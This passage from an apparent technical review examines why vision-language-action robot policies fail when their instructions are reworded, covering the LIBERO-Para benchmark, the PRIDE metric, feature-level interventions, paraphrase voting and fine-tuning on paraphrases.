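Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were beyond the threshold. Kim and colleagues infer that the robots took a different course from the start and had failed to identify the task.

The first half of that inference is stronger than the second. The threshold is generous, so few of the distant failures can be near misses. But a path may differ from the correct one without leading to another task's goal. A robot that stalls above the table or hesitates between two objects also ends up beyond the threshold. A robot that reaches for the right bowl, misses it and then wanders might too, because the method keeps the failed path up to the length of the longest success. The distance is also measured over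 the whole path, so it does not show when the robot went wrong. The researchers repeated the analysis with tighter thresholds, but that can only move more failures into the distant group.

A direct test would compare each failed path with the reference paths of the other nine tasks, which is possible because all ten share a scene. Arora and colleagues report something close to this for their own policy, CoBoVLA. Its first stage translates the sentence into a short code, and the later stages choose the movements from the code and the camera images, not the sentence itself. The code therefore identifies the task the policy has selected before the arm moves. They ran each of the 4,092 paraphrases once, and the last column is calculated from their counts.

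| Code produced for the paraphrase | Trials | Success | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct task | 3,459 | 91.0% | 40% |
| Another LIBERO-Goal task | 181 | 0% | 23% |
| No LIBERO-Goal task | 417 | 32.9% | 36% |
| The correct task plus a superfluous second step | 35 | 100% | 0% |

A paraphrase sometimes makes the robot do the wrong task. In 175 of the 181 trials where the paraphrase produced another task's code, the robot carried out that other task. When "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", the first stage mapped 32 of 34 paraphrases to "put the bowl on the plate". Such substitutions make up less than a quarter of the failures. A larger share comes from misread instructions whose codes belong to none of the ten tasks.

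CoBoVLA differs in design from the seven configurations and was trained on thousands of paraphrases, so its proportions may not apply to them. The result does show that misreading an instruction and choosing another task are separate events. For LIBERO-Para, the path comparison supports the claim that rewording disturbs the robot's path far more often than its precision, but it does not establish how often the robot pursued a different goal.

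### Weighting successes by difficulty

A success rate gives the same credit for success on a close paraphrase, such as "carefully turn on the stove", as on a distant one, such as "is the range hot yet?". Kim and colleagues therefore propose PRIDE, a score that gives more credit for success on paraphrases further from the original instruction, with distance measured in two parts.

Keyword similarity compares content words, leaving out words such as "the" and "on". If the original has the content words o₁ to oₙ and the paraphrase has p₁ to pₘ, then

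Sₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos( e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ) ).

Here e turns a word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The formula matches each original word to the most similar word in the paraphrase and averages the similarities.

Structural similarity compares the grammar. A parser draws each sentence as a tree in which every word hangs from the word it depends on. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree, T, into the other, T′. The labels in the trees are parts of speech and grammatical roles, so exchanging one noun for another should cost nothing. With |T| as the number of words in a tree,

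Sₜ = 1 − TED(T, T′) / ( |T| + |T′| ).

The paraphrase distance combines the two, with α normally set to 0.5:

PD = 1 − ( α Sₖ + (1 − α) Sₜ ).

A successful trial earns PD and a failed one earns 0.

For example, "put the bowl on the stove" might be reworded as "could you put the bowl on the cooktop". "Put" and "bowl" appear in both, so each scores 1. If "stove" and "cooktop" have an illustrative similarity of 0.70, then Sₖ = (1 + 1 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.90. The trees have six and eight words, and inserting "could" and "you" turns the first into the second, so Sₜ = 1 − 2/14 ≈ 0.86. The distance is 1 − (0.45 + 0.43) = 0.12, and the robot scores 0.12 if it puts the bowl on the stove.

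Kim and colleagues do not state, in the main text or the appendix, how they combine these values into one score per model. A plain average is impossible. The mean distance for each type of paraphrase lies between 0.03 and 0.42, so even a policy that never failed would average less than 0.42, or 42 on a scale of 100. The published scores run from 32.0 to 69.2. The most likely formula divides the distance earned by the distance available:

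score = 100 × Σ (PD of successful trials) / Σ (PD of all trials).

This reading agrees with Arora and colleagues, who used the official script and describe PRIDE as weighting each success by the paraphrase's distance. With this weighting, a policy that succeeds on a paraphrase at distance 0.05 and fails on one at 0.45 has a success rate of 50% but a PRIDE score of 10.

PRIDE ranks the seven configurations in the same order as plain success rate, but it lowers some scores more than others. VLA-Adapter drops 22%, from 46.3 to 36.1, while π0.5 drops only 8.4%, from 71.4 to 65.4, so a larger share of VLA-Adapter's successes comes from easy paraphrases. Across paraphrase types, every model tends to succeed less often as the paraphrase gets further from the original instruction, with correlations between distance and success ranging from −0.67 to −0.88.

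PRIDE is less dependable for individual sentences. Kim and colleagues give "turn on the range" a structural distance of 0.38 from "turn on the stove", although only a noun has changed, probably because the two short sentences were parsed differently. With equal weights, PRIDE also counts grammar as much as keywords, but replacing a noun usually lowers success rates more than rearranging the sentence around it.

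### Swings from a single word

Averages over thousands of sentences hide how sharply a policy's success rate can change when a single instruction is reworded. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for pairs of instructions that differ by a single edit but produce very different success rates. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and π0 on simulated copies of real tabletop tasks from the BRIDGE dataset. Its developers had already fine-tuned this version of π0 on reworded instructions.

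| Policy | Wording that works | Success | Wording that fails | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | The same without "purple" | 8% |

The first pair may be a case of keyword triggering. "Hot plate" contains the name of a different object, and the LIBERO-Goal scene has both a stove and a plate. Watts and Cui report how often the robot succeeded with each wording, but not whether it reached for the plate, so this remains a guess.

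The second pair seems contradictory, because "turn on the stove" is itself a canonical instruction in LIBERO-Goal. The 6% can hardly come from that task, because a success rate that low would limit π0.5 to 90.6% on the suite, and it scores 97% to 98%. The figure more likely comes from a different scene, in one of the LIBERO tasks outside π0.5's fine-tuning data. If so, an instruction that works reliably in the scene where the policy learned it almost always fails in another, while a synonym absent from the canonical instructions succeeds every time.

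Changing only the capitalization of "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points on one task. A language model may split the two spellings into different tokens. The effect of a rewording can also reverse between tasks. Calling the eggplant "purple" raised success by 61 points in the example above but lowered it by 30 in another task. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success for both policies, by 19 points for π0 and 56 for π0.5.

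To rule out chance, Watts and Cui ran each phrase 72 times with π0 and 50 times with π0.5. They kept a pair only if a two-proportion z test, which checks whether two success rates differ by more than random variation would explain, gave p < 0.05. For π0.5 they also required a gap of at least 18 points. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they acknowledge that about 21 of the 426 candidate pairs for π0.5 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance alone.

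This objection doesn't affect the largest swings. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 trials per phrase and success rates around 50%, two phrases would then have to differ by nearly 40 points for the difference to be significant. The 98-point and 94-point swings and the 56-point loss from "dish" are large enough, but a 20-point gap is not.

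The missing correction matters more for judging the overall pattern. Among tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% of the candidate pairs showed a significant swing, far more than chance would produce. Among the other tasks, 5% did, which is about the share expected if wording made no difference. A few of those swings may be real, but a 5% share is not evidence that π0.5 is generally sensitive to single words on unfamiliar tasks.

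### What the best wording can achieve

If wording can make a policy fail at a task it is able to do, some rephrasings should work better than the canonical instruction. Watts and Cui used an "oracle phrase search" to estimate how much success the best phrasing could add. For each task, a model wrote 16 rephrasings, the simulated robot tried each one, and the model received the results before writing the next 16. After three rounds, the researchers retested the best phrase. For π0, the retest included six table layouts that had not been used to choose the phrase. The gain was just as large on those layouts, so it does not come from choosing a phrase that scored well by chance.

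The search for π0 covered twelve tasks. Five use only nouns that occur in the BRIDGE training language, and the other seven include at least one noun that does not. With canonical instructions, π0 scored 21 points higher on the five tasks with familiar nouns. With the best phrase for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. Most of the apparent difficulty with new objects therefore came from the wording, since the robot could already make the necessary movements.

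The same search helped π0.5 less. The policy was tested on ten LIBERO tasks from its fine-tuning data and eighteen others. With canonical instructions, its success rate was 97% on the familiar tasks and 52% on the unfamiliar ones. With the best phrases, the rates were 99% and 66%. The gap fell from 45 points to 33, so wording accounted for only about a quarter of it. The unfamiliar tasks differ from the familiar ones in more than a noun, and rewording an instruction cannot make the policy perform a movement it has not learned.

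Deliberately convoluted instructions cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on the familiar tasks, but only from 52% to 48% on the unfamiliar ones. The second drop may be small only because π0.5 relies less on the instruction on the unfamiliar tasks, as Watts and Cui suspect.

An oracle search is useful as a diagnostic but impractical for running a robot, because finding a phrase that works takes hundreds of trials on each task. It also selects phrases that work for any reason, including those that happen to trigger a useful movement. Success with such a phrase shows that the policy has the skill, but not that it interpreted the request correctly.

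### Whether the paraphrases keep the meaning

Language models now write most of the test sentences and often check them too, and people do not always agree with their verdicts.

In the strictest check, reported in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, an author rejected about a third of the machine-approved paraphrases. A paraphrase passed only if a robot that did exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. The author did not know which type of paraphrase or which suite each sentence came from, but did know the study's hypotheses. Acceptance was much higher in the study by Kim and colleagues, where fifteen people judged 205 pairs from LIBERO-Para and a majority accepted all but one. At least twelve of the fifteen accepted 183 of the pairs, or 89%.

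Part of the difference comes from what the fifteen judges were asked, which was whether both sentences would lead to the same successful behaviour in the LIBERO-Goal scene. By that standard, "container" can replace "bowl" if the scene makes the reference clear, even though the words are not equivalent in general. The judges also saw the original beside the paraphrase, which made it easy to tell what "container" meant. The robot receives only "Is the spread supposed to go in the container?" and must work out what to do from a table that also holds a plate and a wine bottle.

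The results give only limited support to the idea that renaming objects lowers success so much because the new names are vague. Kim and colleagues separated common synonyms, such as "range" for "stove", from substitutes that depend on context, such as "vessel" for "bowl". When nothing else in the sentence changed, average success was 71.8% with the common synonyms and 70.3% with the contextual substitutes. The two groups overlap, but if vagueness were the main problem, success should have been clearly lower with the contextual substitutes.

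For indirect requests, the disagreement is about what the speaker wants. Most of the 22 pairs that failed the twelve-vote rule turned a command into a suggestion, a statement or an indirect request. A person who remarks that the stove is still off may want the robot to turn it on, or may just be reporting a fact. A robot that does nothing in response fails the benchmark, even though it may have understood the sentence.

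Watts and Cui discarded eight of the 23 significant sets of phrases for π0.5 because the phrase with the lower success rate could refer to more than one object in the scene. They kept sets in which the ambiguous phrase did better, because ambiguity can't explain a higher success rate.

The type of rewording affects success more than the inclusion of doubtful paraphrases. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, excluding those paraphrases shrinks OpenVLA-OFT's drop in success on LIBERO-Goal by only 1.8 points. On LIBERO-Spatial, simple word substitutions lower the original OpenVLA's success by 14.8 points, typing errors and odd capitals by 28.8, and complete changes of sentence structure by 48.0. Structure matters more here than for most configurations in LIBERO-Para. This may be partly because LIBERO-Spatial identifies the target by a phrase such as "between the plate and the ramekin",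 which a restructured sentence moves or breaks up.

### A rewording hidden in the simulator

Testers can also change the instruction without knowing it. Arora and colleagues found that some modified copies of the LIBERO software take the instruction from a text field inside the task file, while standard LIBERO takes it from the file's name. The two differ in five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. For example, "open the middle drawer of the cabinet" becomes "open the middle layer of the drawer".

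They ran both versions on those five tasks, with ten trials each. SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 trials with the standard sentences and in 11 of 50 with the reworded ones. Even CoBoVLA, which they had trained on many paraphrases, dropped from 46 to 28. SmolVLA's drop lowers its score for the whole suite by 26 points.

Published scores for SmolVLA on LIBERO-Goal with supposedly canonical instructions range from 72.0% to 92%. Arora and colleagues do not trace that spread to the text field, and other differences in the test set-up could cause it. But if the software has already reworded half of the canonical instructions, the measured drop in success from paraphrasing will be too small.

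## Why a reworded instruction leads to the wrong action

If a robot can "turn on the stove" but fails to "turn on the cooktop", it may not have identified the task from the second instruction. Or the backbone may have identified it, but the part of the network that produces movement may have responded wrongly to the backbone's output.

Kim and colleagues argue that the policy never identifies the task. This lost-task explanation has four premises:

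1. Fine-tuning pairs each task with one sentence, so a few familiar words are enough to select the right movement.
2. The policy learns to rely on those words, especially the names of objects.
3. A paraphrase replaces them.
4. Nothing inside the network then identifies the task, and the robot does something else.

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, place the fault later. Their misreading explanation also has four premises:

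1. The backbone's features for a paraphrase still identify the task.
2. Those features nevertheless differ from the features of the canonical instruction.
3. The part that produces movement has only ever learned from canonical features.
4. It reacts to the difference and outputs the wrong movement.

Both explanations fit the main results from LIBERO-Para. Renaming an object could remove a keyword or shift the features, and either fault could send the arm far off course. Results from policies with frozen backbones count against one version of the lost-task explanation, in which fine-tuning erases the backbone's knowledge of synonyms. π0.5 with a frozen backbone still lost 39.5 points when instructions were paraphrased, and SmolVLA, whose text network also stays frozen, lost even more.

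### Reading the task from the first movements

Yin and Zhang ran most of their experiments on VLA-Adapter because its parts are easy to separate. Its backbone, Qwen, processes the instruction and passes features to Bridge-Attention, a separate network of 24 blocks that outputs the next eight actions.

Their retrieval test checks whether the predicted actions still identify the task after a rewording:

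1. They took 100 opening camera views from LIBERO-Goal, ten per task.
2. For each view, the policy predicted actions for all ten canonical instructions, which gave ten reference movements.
3. The policy then received a paraphrase in the same view. Yin and Zhang centred and rescaled the predicted actions and measured their distance from each reference.
4. They counted a hit if the nearest reference belonged to the correct task. Guessing would score 10%.

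They also measured how far the actions moved from the correct reference when the instruction named another task. The third column gives that distance divided by the distance for a paraphrase, so a value above 1 means the paraphrase changed the actions less than naming another task did. The last column gives the success rate in complete trials with hand-written paraphrases.

| Policy | Retrieval hits | Wrong-task distance / paraphrase distance | Success with paraphrases |
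|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5% | 2.8 | 56% |
| SmolVLA | 51.6% | 1.9 | 7% |
| π0.5 | 94.1% | 4.1 | 90% |

Yin and Zhang conclude that a complete loss of the task can't explain the failures, but they caution that the averages don't imply perfect comprehension in every failed trial. The caution matters because VLA-Adapter missed the task in about a third of the retrieval cases and failed in 44% of the complete trials. If the two rates are comparable, all the successful trials could come from cases where retrieval found the task (a hit). That would leave only 11.5 percentage points of hits for the failures, enough to cover about a quarter of them. For SmolVLA, the same calculation gives a hit in at least about half of the failures.

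The test is also easy because each task has one hand-written paraphrase, and the paraphrases keep almost every object name. For example, "put the bowl on the stove" becomes "set the bowl down onto the stovetop". A policy that reacted only to nouns would also score far above chance, so success on this test does not rule out keyword triggering.

Another difficulty is that the test measures the predicted actions, which come after the supposed misreading. A hit means the policy has already produced something close to the correct movement. If the trial then fails, the movement may have been too inaccurate, or the policy may have gone wrong later. SmolVLA is the clearest example, with hits in about half of the cases but almost no successful trials.

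A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained simple classifiers on the internal features of five VLAs. The classifiers recognised the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, even though changing the prompt often had little effect on what the robot did. To find out what the features do, researchers have to change them and watch the robot. In four of the five VLAs, editing the backbone's features at the instruction's position made the policy select the right goal without any instruction. This supports the view that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement, as the misreading explanation assumes.

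### Three interventions on VLA-Adapter

Yin and Zhang ran a canonical instruction and its paraphrase under identical conditions. Just before the final Bridge-Attention block, they replaced the Qwen feature from the paraphrase run with the one from the canonical run and kept all other inputs the same. The swap removed 96.8% of the difference between the two runs' predicted actions and raised the success rate from 60% to 96%. When they inserted a feature from another task instead, the predicted actions shifted toward that task.

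The swap shows that the failure enters through one input to one block. Correcting that input was enough, so the images, the robot's state and the movement skills were all adequate. But the swap doesn't show what was wrong with the paraphrase's feature. The canonical feature carries the correct task, so the swap would work equally well whether the paraphrase's feature held the task in an unfamiliar form or didn't hold it at all. The wrong-task result reinforces this objection, since the block apparently follows whatever task it receives.

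The fixed-image test avoids that problem. In VLA-Adapter, Qwen processes the camera image together with the instruction, and a separate visual route also carries the image to the action network. Yin and Zhang gave Qwen the same dummy picture in every trial and left the other route unchanged, which raised success on LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 61.6%. The dummy picture contains no hint about the task, and the instructions were the same as before, so the words must have carried usable information in the trials that improved.

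Paraphrasing lowers VLA-Adapter's score by 51.4 points. The dummy picture restored 14.8 of them, or 29%, and a fixed natural photograph restored only 7.2. These gains are too small to support Yin and Zhang's claim that processing the image and words jointly is the root cause of the altered features.

Their third intervention removes the effect of wording from the features. A feature is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Yin and Zhang compared canonical and paraphrased instructions for eight tasks and found 32 directions along which rewording consistently moves the point. They then deleted those directions from the features of the two remaining tasks, and repeated the procedure until every task had been left out once. If u₁ to u₃₂ are perpendicular directions of length one and h is the feature, the deletion is

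h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · uᵢ) uᵢ.

Deleting the selected directions reduced the gap between the actions for canonical and paraphrased instructions from 0.436 to 0.228, while deleting 32 random directions left it at 0.439. In 20 complete trials, deleting the selected directions raised successes from 11 to 18.

This result is the best evidence for the misreading explanation. The directions come from other tasks, so they can't give the policy information about which task to do, and deleting them can only expose information the feature already contains. Still, about half of the action gap remained, and there were only 20 trials. The ten tasks also share objects such as the bowl and the stove, so the directions might not generalize to unfamiliar objects.

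The result may not carry over to other designs either. Yin and Zhang repeated the feature swap at each layer of SmolVLA and π0.5. They measured recovery as

1 − d(swapped, canonical) / d(paraphrase, canonical),

where d is the average distance between two sets of predicted actions. The best single layer recovered 10.5% of the gap in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, so neither has one point that controls the task.

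The researchers had also set three conditions in advance for a breakdown point common to all architectures: a clear drop in how well the features identify the task, recovery of at least half the action gap, and control by features from a wrong task. No model met all three. VLA-Adapter's final block easily meets the recovery condition and seems to meet the control condition, so it probably lacks the drop in task information. That drop would be expected if the action network garbled a task that the backbone had identified correctly.

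Policies sometimes misidentify the task before the robot moves. For example, Arora and colleagues traced roughly 60% of CoBoVLA's paraphrase failures to a misread instruction.

### Replacing the text encoder

Yin and Zhang's remedy, Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR), changes how the instruction reaches the action network:

1. A frozen text encoder, T5-large, processes the instruction without seeing any image.
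2. The original backbone still receives the camera images, but its instruction is always "perform the task", so it can't pass on any particular wording.
3. A small trainable layer feeds T5's features into the point where the policy combines language with the scene.
4. The action expert starts again from random values and learns from the canonical demonstrations. It sees no paraphrases.

| Policy | Version | Canonical instructions | LIBERO-Para |
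|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Original | 98.2% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | T5 added, original instruction kept | 97.0% | 47.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | GSR | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | Original | 72.0% | 4.5% |
| SmolVLA | T5 added, original instruction kept | 76.0% | 13.5% |
| SmolVLA | GSR | 78.0% | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | Original | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | GSR | 91.0% | 75.6% |
| π0.5 | GSR, trained twice as long | 96.0% | 75.8% |

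GSR brings large gains for the two small policies, but adding T5 while the backbone still receives the instruction does little for VLA-Adapter, because its action network keeps relying on the backbone even though T5's features are more robust to paraphrases. In a test with conflicting instructions, VLA-Adapter's success fell from 47.3% to 5.1% when the backbone received the wrong instruction and T5 the right one, but only to 44.0% when the instructions were reversed. The two sources always agreed during training, so training did not teach the network to rely on T5 instead.

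For π0.5, Yin and Zhang kept the real instruction in the backbone and added T5 only as a supplement, and success on paraphrases rose by two points. Giving the backbone a wrong instruction cut success to 2.9%, while giving T5 a wrong one left it at 74.0%, so T5 has little influence on what this policy does. With longer training, π0.5 still loses 20 points to paraphrases, about as many as before. Adding T5 therefore does little to explain why π0.5 fails. With T5, π0.5 did score 70.4 on PRIDE, against 69.2 for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. According to Yin and Zhang's appendix, PRIDE divides the paraphrase distance of the successful trials by that of all trials.

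The gains for the small policies are also inconclusive, because GSR changes both the route and the text encoder. Yin and Zhang's comparisons suggest that the encoder is crucial. On VLA-Adapter, a version of GSR that used Qwen instead of T5 brought no improvement. They also built a new policy, ParaVLA, in which T5 processes the words, a separate vision network processes the images, and only the action expert combines their outputs. It succeeded in 92% of trials with canonical instructions and 91% with the hand-written paraphrases. When they replaced T5 with the language network from SmolVLA's backbone, the rates fell to 85% and 41%.

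ParaVLA keeps words and images separate with either text encoder, so separation alone is not enough to make a policy robust. T5 may help by placing sentences with similar meanings closer together, so that an action expert trained on one sentence also responds correctly to another. Even with T5, success drops considerably when the objects have new names. On the full LIBERO-Para set, ParaVLA's success rate is 72.5%, about 20 points below its canonical score.

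Other evidence also makes it hard to single out the route from the backbone to the action expert as the cause. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, a VLA called UnifoLM-VLA-0 had the best LIBERO-Para score, 82.2%, without being adapted to the benchmark. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes the robustness of its policy, w²VLA, to the way the backbone's signal reaches the action expert. w²VLA scored 18.3 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than OTTER, a policy of similar size that also has a frozen backbone. But that score covers visual changes as well as wording, and a planner in w²VLA reduces each sentence to a skill and an object before the action expert receives any input.

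Yin and Zhang also tested GSR on a real two-armed robot, with six tasks and five trials per task for each wording. The original VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded, while GSR succeeded in 50% of trials with canonical instructions and 40% with paraphrases. The original policy's behavior shows that a backbone can receive an instruction without the action network learning to use it. Because that policy failed even with canonical instructions, the experiment can't show how much GSR reduces the drop in success caused by rewording.

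### Which words affect the action expert

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations in LIBERO-Long and changed the instruction in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general term, such as "fruit" for "apple"
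- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that was not in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

To find the layers where the change mattered, they used activation patching, a swap similar to Yin and Zhang's. They ran the policy with the altered instruction, restored the original activity in one layer and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed. Since this takes a separate run for every layer, they first estimated the effects with attribution patching, a gradient-based method that needs less computation.

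By that estimate, reversed directions had the largest effect in the early layers of both policies, while synonyms and absent objects had much smaller effects. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. GR00T is therefore probably making little use of the noun, and its weak reaction to synonyms may not reflect robustness. It can ignore much of the noun's meaning in LIBERO-Long because the scenes often reveal the task. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that such layouts probably make the policies look less sensitive to language than they are.

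In GR00T, reversing a direction in the instruction barely altered the overall arrangement of the internal features but strongly affected the predicted movement. The misreading explanation requires a similar effect, where a small shift in the features can greatly change the action. But reversing the direction also changed the instruction's meaning, so the strong reaction may have been correct.

The findings for π0.5 are less certain. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5, and for reversed directions in π0.5 the two had opposite signs. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every prediction with the original demonstration and ran no complete trials. Their experiment can therefore show that replacing "left" with "right" changes the predicted movement, but not whether the robot would go right.

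### When the wording matters during a task

An instruction's influence on the robot changes during a trial, even though its wording stays the same. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Does Language Matter?* by translating the LIBERO instructions into nine languages, from French to Thai, which kept the meaning but replaced nearly all the words. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.9% to between 6% and 15%, and π0.5's fell from 97.6% to between 11% and 17%. Both ranges are close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten tasks.

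OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction on LIBERO-Object, yet translating the instruction into Arabic lowered its score by 25 points, and translating it into Chinese lowered it by 22. French, Spanish and Portuguese translations lowered it by less than two. Unfamiliar language can apparently disturb the robot's movement even when the scene reveals the task. An action network that responds badly to unfamiliar features can explain these drops, but a failure to identify the task can't.

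For each step of a trial, Dong and colleagues compared the policy's internal features under the English and the translated instruction. The differences were concentrated in certain steps, and these were similar across languages. They also estimated how strongly the predicted action depended on words as opposed to images:

rₜ = (average gradient for the words) / (average gradient for the images + ε).

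A gradient measures how much the action would change if an input changed slightly, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Steps with a high ratio also tended to show large differences between the languages.

Dong and colleagues then examined 100 failed trials and noted when each first went irrecoverably wrong. In 53, the arm was moving to its target, and in 18 it was grasping the object. But the arm has to reach its target before it can do anything else, so many failures with other causes would also begin at that stage. A comparison with failures under English instructions would show how much of the pattern is due to language.

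They also tried to correct the features while the robot was working. At each step, the method looks up the five most similar features from English training runs and moves the current feature h toward their weighted average h̄:

h′ = h + α(h̄ − h).

The constant α controls the strength of the correction and is set to 1.0 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.8 for π0.5. The method applies the correction only at steps that resemble the half of steps most sensitive to language. Depending on the language, average success across the four suites rose from 55–61% to 80–82% for π0.5 and from 51–65% to 63–71% for OpenVLA-OFT.

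Dong and colleagues conclude that coping with different wording depends fundamentally on individual steps. Correcting a random half of the steps helped much less than correcting the sensitive ones, particularly for π0.5. But correcting every step worked almost as well as correcting only the sensitive ones, with an average difference of less than one point for each policy. The choice of steps therefore matters mainly when the method can correct only some of them.

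The correction is also a fairer test of the two explanations than inserting the canonical feature, because the lookup, as Dong and colleagues describe it, depends only on similarity and is not given the correct task. On LIBERO-Goal, it raised π0.5's success rate to between 52% and 62%, so in many trials the features for the foreign sentence still identified the right task. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed between 11% and 16%. Either its features no longer identified the task, or the lookup mostly returned features from the wrong tasks.

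## What makes policies tolerate rewording, and what does not

Trying a remedy for paraphrase failures also tests an explanation of what causes them. If the cause is random error in the predicted movements, combining several predictions should help. If the policy has memorised one sentence per task, training on more varied sentences should help more. If the policy has the skill but can't interpret the request, rewording the request beforehand may be enough.

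### Voting over paraphrases

Language models often answer more accurately when a program samples several answers and keeps the most common one. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* applies this idea to robots. A program phrases the instruction in several ways, the policy predicts an action for each phrasing, and the robot executes the medoid, which is the action with the smallest total distance to the others. Averaging the actions would be riskier, because the average of a grasp from the left and a grasp from the right could drive the gripper into the object.

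Suppose the correct movement is 10 mm. The canonical instruction yields 10 mm, and two paraphrases yield 14 mm and 15 mm. The total distances from each value to the other two are 9, 5 and 6 mm. The vote selects the value with the smallest total, so the robot moves 14 mm and the correct action is rejected as an outlier.

Whether combining predictions helps depends on the kind of error. Let a* be a correct action, bₖ the systematic error that comes with wording k (its bias) and εₖ random noise that averages zero, so that the predicted action is Aₖ = a* + bₖ + εₖ. If Ā is the average of K predictions, its expected squared error is

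E‖Ā − a*‖² = ‖ (1/K) Σ bₖ ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖εₖ‖².

The expected squared error of a predicted movement is its squared bias plus its variance. If a paraphrase shifts the prediction by 4 mm and the noise has a variance of 4 mm², one prediction has an expected squared error of 16 + 4 = 20 mm². Averaging four predictions from that paraphrase reduces the variance to 1 mm² and the error to 17 mm². Averaging one prediction from each of four paraphrases gives the same error if their biases also average 4 mm, but only 1 mm² if the biases cancel out. A single prediction from an unbiased canonical instruction has an error of 4 mm².

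The paper tested voting on the original OpenVLA in LIBERO-Spatial, with 250 trials per row.

| Action executed at each step | Success | Difference from canonical (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical instruction | 85.6% | – |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% | −38.0 |
| Medoid of three paraphrases | 53.2% | −32.4 |
| Paraphrase with the most confident prediction | 57.6% | −28.0 |
| Medoid of four random samples from one paraphrase | 58.0% | −27.6 |
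| Random pick from the canonical instruction and three paraphrases | 66.4% | −19.2 |
| Medoid of the canonical instruction and three paraphrases | 68.8% | −16.8 |
| Medoid of four random samples from the canonical instruction | 86.4% | +0.8 |

The medoid of three paraphrases is the realistic case, because a user doesn't know the training sentence. It scores 5.6 points higher than a single paraphrase, which is within the margin of error, and 32.4 points lower than the canonical instruction. Sampling one paraphrase four times recovers 10.4 points, so reducing noise helps somewhat, but most of the loss remains.

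Adding the canonical instruction to the vote helps mainly because the robot then sometimes follows it. The vote picks the medoid, which is the action closest overall to the others. This was the canonical instruction's action at 28% of steps, barely more than the 25% expected by chance, and voting did little better than picking a wording at random. The policy's confidence is also a poor guide to which wording to follow, since it was highest for the canonical instruction at only 37% of steps.

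The paper concludes that the paraphrases share a bias, which no vote among them can remove. The results rule out random noise as the main cause, but they don't quite establish a shared bias. A medoid has to be one of the candidates, so it would also be wrong if each paraphrase sent the arm off course in a different direction, even if the average of the candidates were right.

Voting does little for OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger policy, either. On LIBERO-Goal, a single paraphrase lowers its score by 10.4 points, and using the medoid of three paraphrases recovers 3.6 of those points. Processing four wordings takes OpenVLA-OFT about three times as long as processing one.

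### Training on paraphrases

The audit by Wanna and colleagues did not determine whether the narrow language of robot data causes paraphrase failures. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* tests this for the fine-tuning stage. After OpenVLA's usual fine-tuning on LIBERO-Spatial, the researchers trained it for another 2,000 steps with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. They kept the images and actions the same but replaced the instruction in every training example with a paraphrase. The ten tasks had 210 paraphrases in total. A control version went through the same extra training with the canonical instructions.

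| Version of OpenVLA | Canonical instruction | Paraphrases used in training | Withheld paraphrases | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | – |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |

With training on varied sentences, the policy's loss from paraphrasing fell from 38.0 points to −2.0, so it did marginally better with a paraphrase than with the canonical instruction. The control still lost 32.0 points. In a second run with a different random seed, paraphrasing lowered the trained policy's score by 2.0 points and the control's by 36.8. The improvement therefore came from the varied sentences rather than the additional training.

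The training losses also show that OpenVLA had tied its actions closely to the canonical instructions. The losses at the first step of the extra training imply that the model typically gave each demonstrated action token a probability of 99.98% with the canonical instruction and about 7% with a paraphrase.

The improvement carried over to new wording. The trained policy handled paraphrases withheld from training as well as those it had seen, even though the withheld ones were more conversational, with polite phrases and filler words. Typing errors and odd capitals, which were absent from the training data, still lowered its success by 6.8 points, compared with 28.8 points before the training. However, the same language model wrote both the withheld and the training sentences, and the paraphrases generally keep the references to objects. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the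 policy would perform with people's own wording or with renamed objects.

The same method worked on LIBERO-Goal, where the policy can't rely on the scene. Before the extra training, paraphrased instructions lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 36.8 points. Afterwards, they lowered it by 4.0 points, compared with 43.6 for the control. For OpenVLA-OFT, the drop shrank from 10.4 points to zero on the paraphrases used in training and from 8.0 to 2.0 on withheld ones. But the extra training also lowered that model's success rate with canonical instructions from 100% to 96.8%.

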